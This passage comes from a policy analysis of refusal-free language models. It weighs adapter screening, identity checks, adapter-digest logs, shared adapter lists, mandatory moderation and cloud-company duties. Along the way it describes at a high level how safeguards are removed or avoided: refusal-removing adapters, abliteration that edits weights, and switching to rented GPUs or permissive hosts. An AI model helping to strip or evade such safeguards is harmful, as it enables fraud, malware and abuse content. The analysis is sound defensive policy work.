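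The study classed 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious because they were designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It classed the other 75% as ambiguous. A hacking tool may belong to an authorized security tester, and a seemingly harmless chatbot can write scam emails, so the 25% isn't an estimate of criminal use. The projects had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) in total, an average of seven each, so many may have hardly any users.

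Lin and colleagues reached a much lower figure with human reviewers. Of 229 GitHub applications, they classed only 14, or 6%, as built for malicious purposes. They labelled all 14 as "not safe for work" role-play or storytelling, a category that included a program that imitates Hitler. The two studies also differ on what counts as malicious. Sexual fiction between adult characters is lawful in many countries, although some of the role-play Lin and colleagues describe involves children.

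They also found 52 websites running on uncensored models. Thirty-seven offered "not safe for work" role-play, and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play service, Muah.AI, had more than 14,000 active users, and subscriptions started at $19.99 a month. Journalists had reported that it contained prompts describing child sexual abuse. The service later began removing such prompts, but some users found ways around the rules.

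These websites are more relevant to hosts than most of the GitHub projects. A program on GitHub often runs on its user's own computer, while a website with thousands of users needs servers. If an outside host provides them, the host can affect all of the site's users by unloading one model. The site's owner could still move to another host or buy machines.

### The hardware that the largest models need

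A model's weights take up this much memory:

memory in gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per weight / 8

At 4 bits per weight, a trillion-parameter model therefore takes up 500 GB. The table compares several sizes, using the 80 GB GPUs from earlier sections and Fireworks AI's price of $8 per GPU-hour.

| Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | 80 GB GPUs needed | Rental per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
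| 8 billion | 4 GB | 1, or a laptop | $8 |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | 1 | $8 |
| 357 billion | 179 GB | 3 | $24 |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 7 | $56 |
| 2.78 trillion | 1,390 GB | 18 | $144 |

*Weights only. The KV cache needs more memory, so a real service would use more GPUs.*

Screening an adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model does little to restrict access, because the customer could run the same model on a laptop. 10a Labs found that 41% of the uncensored repositories it catalogued were for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Running a trillion-parameter model would require a machine that few individuals own.

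Someone who needed a trillion-parameter model for one hour could rent GPUs for about $56 instead of buying them, and set up the software without using an inference host's adapter service. They could also keep the weights in ordinary computer memory, which costs less than GPU memory, but the model would produce text slowly. The hardware barrier is therefore a matter of money, skill and speed, and it would stop a casual user more reliably than an organized group.

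Hosts that accept refusal-free models openly also weaken the barrier. Featherless' catalogue can include any popular public model that fits one of its listed model classes, which go up to 2.78 trillion parameters. Featherless limits private models to 72 billion parameters, so a customer can't bring their own refusal-free version of the largest models. But if somebody publishes such a version and 100 people download it, Featherless' rules make it available automatically.

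### How much screening could change

The effect of screening depends on three quantities:

share stopped = H × R × (1 − S)

- H is the share of would-be misusers who try to upload an adapter to a host that screens.
- R is the share of their adapters that the host catches.
- S is the share of those caught who then find a substitute.

Suppose 30% would upload to such a host (H), the host catches 90% of their adapters (R), and two-thirds of the people it catches go elsewhere (S). Screening then stops 0.3 × 0.9 × 1/3, or 9%. These numbers are invented, and no study has measured H or S. But a better detector might achieve little, because raising R from 90% to 100% would add only one percentage point in this example, while halving S would double the share stopped.

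The case against screening is that S is probably high, because a refused customer can download a copy, rent a GPU or subscribe to Featherless for $25, all without changing the adapter.

Screening could even make misuse harder to detect. A mainstream host can run a moderation classifier on a fraud service's requests and suspend its account. If the host turns the service away, the service may move to a company that promises not to log prompts or to an unmonitored private machine. A host might sometimes prevent more harm by running a suspicious adapter behind a classifier than by rejecting it.

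The best evidence on the other side suggests that convenience influences what people build. 10a Labs found that new GitHub applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. The rise began before the surge in new models and coincided with improvements to Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a model on the user's own computer with one command. Ollama appears in the descriptions of 43% of the applications, compared with 14% for direct downloads from Hugging Face. Models from the Dolphin family power 30% of the applications, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to Dolphin's place in Ollama's catalogue.

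If small differences in convenience affect what developers choose, a host that refuses some adapters may discourage people who wouldn't bother to look for another way to run them. But the timing is only suggestive, because AI tools also made it easier to write software of every kind in 2025, and the number of applications might have grown without Ollama.

Screening has a second benefit that doesn't depend on S. The small firm in the earlier examples, which downloaded a fiction adapter without knowing that it removed refusals, wasn't trying to get around anything. If its host ran a refusal test and warned it, the firm could choose another adapter before offering its app to the public. That warning is still useful when refusal-free models are easy to get elsewhere, because the easy supply makes such accidents more likely as more models are built from refusal-free ones. Lin and colleagues found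 744 models made by merging one or more uncensored models with others.

### People with good reasons to want fewer refusals

Featherless says most people come to uncensored models for fiction and role-play. A crime novelist, for example, needs a model that won't stop in the middle of a murder scene. Other people use these models for security work, research on harmful text or creating examples to train moderation classifiers. 10a Labs' count also includes document-processing programs, whose developers may want a model that won't unexpectedly refuse an ordinary file.

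Not all of these users need an adapter that removes every refusal. *Ablating Safety* (Isaac and Gervais, 2026) found that training an adapter on authorized security tasks greatly improved small models' performance with little increase in unsafe answers to other requests. A host could recommend such adapters to security testers and reserve closer checks for adapters that remove all refusals.

A narrower adapter is less useful to a novelist, whose characters might do almost anything. It also requires training data and some skill, while a refusal-free model is ready to use. If mainstream hosts banned every refusal-removing adapter, many lawful users would probably move to the hosts that sell such models openly. Those hosts would then earn more, and the added harmless traffic would make the fraud service harder to notice.

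### Identity checks for some customers

A host could verify a customer's identity before running an adapter that failed a refusal test or was made for a very large model. If each check cost $2, checking 2,000 customers would cost $4,000. Having someone review all their adapters at $25 each would cost $50,000.

An identity check gives the host someone to hold responsible, which makes the indemnities in its contract worth more. It would also help the host apply the looser blocking suggested earlier to customers whose work it has verified.

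The main objection is privacy. A novelist may not want a file linking their legal name to violent or sexual writing, and a leak could expose thousands of such customers. Criminals can use stolen identities, so honest customers may lose the most privacy. Other hosts will also compete for customers who dislike the check. Venice's *Privacy*, for example, mentions accounts identified by a cryptocurrency wallet. Checking only customers whose adapters fail a test would reduce the number of people affected.

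### Adapter identifiers in logs

A host could record exactly which adapter answered each request without keeping the prompt or the answer. Each record would contain the adapter's SHA-256 digest, the account, the time and the number of tokens. At 100 bytes each, a billion records would take up 100 GB, which is cheap to store.

If police later traced a scam email to an account, the host could find out which adapter had been running and whether other accounts had uploaded the same file. The adapter's name wouldn't be enough to identify it, because some systems let a customer replace the weights and keep the name.

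Companies that promise privacy already keep similar records. Venice doesn't store prompts or answers from normal use, but it may process the selected model, token counts, timestamps, account identifiers and IP addresses for purposes such as billing and preventing abuse. Adding a digest of each adapter to records like these would be a small change.

The main objection to relying on logs is that they help only after something has gone wrong, and only if an investigator can connect the harm to a host. Logs can also be sensitive even if they don't contain any text. A record that somebody used an erotic role-play adapter every night for a year reveals a lot about that person, so the host would need to limit who can read the logs and delete them after a fixed period.

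### Shared lists of known adapters

Hosts could share a list of adapters that remove refusals, so that each file needs only one review. Online platforms already share such lists for known images of child sexual abuse. In a typical month, 338 original uncensored models appear. If each review took half an hour and cost $25, reviewing them all would cost $8,450 a month, or $1,690 per host if five hosts split it.

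A list of digests would miss altered copies, as described in the section on weight inspection, and nobody has tested the more flexible method, matching by direction, on language models.

A bigger problem is that refusal-removing adapters are usually lawful, unlike abuse images. If one host rejects a novelist's adapter, the novelist can try another, but if five hosts reject everything on a shared list, a single reviewer's decision could shut the novelist out of all five. The list should therefore record test results, such as "refused 3% of harmful prompts", and let each host decide what to do. It would also need an appeals process, which would add to the cost.

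### Mandatory moderation

A law or an industry standard could require every host to check requests and answers with a moderation classifier. This would catch some harmful requests whether the model had lost its refusals through an adapter, a merge or an upload of full weights. It would also apply to hosts like Featherless and Arli AI, which have no reason to reject refusal-free models.

By the earlier estimates, a small classifier adds about 20% to the computing needed for an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% for a 70-billion-parameter one. The added cost would most affect hosts that sell small models at low prices. People can also run small models at home, where the requirement would have no effect.

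The main objection is that a mandatory classifier would bring back many of the refusals that lawful customers pay to avoid. The rule could cover only the most serious categories, such as child sexual abuse and help with mass-casualty weapons, and leave violent fiction alone. The policy layer at abliteration.ai suggests how this might work. The law could set a few rules for everyone and let customers write the rest.

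Encryption makes the rule harder to apply. Venice's end-to-end encrypted mode uses a protected environment like the one described earlier, and Venice has to switch off features that need readable text outside it, such as web search. A classifier would have to run inside the protected environment with the model. If hosts had no approved way to do that, a moderation law could amount to a ban on encrypted inference.

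### Wider duties on cloud companies

Someone who rents GPUs directly can avoid every rule aimed at inference hosts. Some proposals therefore focus on the companies that own the machines. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and colleagues, proposed four roles for these companies: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules. The paper is mainly about customers who use enormous amounts of computing to train the most advanced models.

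Refusal-removing adapters take very little computation to train. The earlier example of tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens took 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, which a data-centre GPU performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in 20 minutes. A cloud company looking for enormous training runs would never notice one this small, and a threshold low enough to catch it would also cover almost every customer who trains anything.

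Lin and colleagues proposed in 2025 that cloud companies and online training services vet the data customers train on. This suits a service that receives the dataset, as Together AI does when customers train on its platform. A company that only rents out machines would have to search its customers' private files, which could include medical records and trade secrets. The search would also miss people who use abliteration, which removes refusals by editing the weights directly and involves no training.

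Running a refusal-free model is also hard for a cloud company to detect, because a rented machine does the same arithmetic for a trillion-parameter model with or without a refusal-removing adapter. The company could verify who rents large groups of GPUs and keep billing records, which would let it respond to a specific complaint, at about the same cost per customer as an inference host. To learn more, it would have to monitor its customers' programs, and many businesses rent machines on the understanding that it won't.
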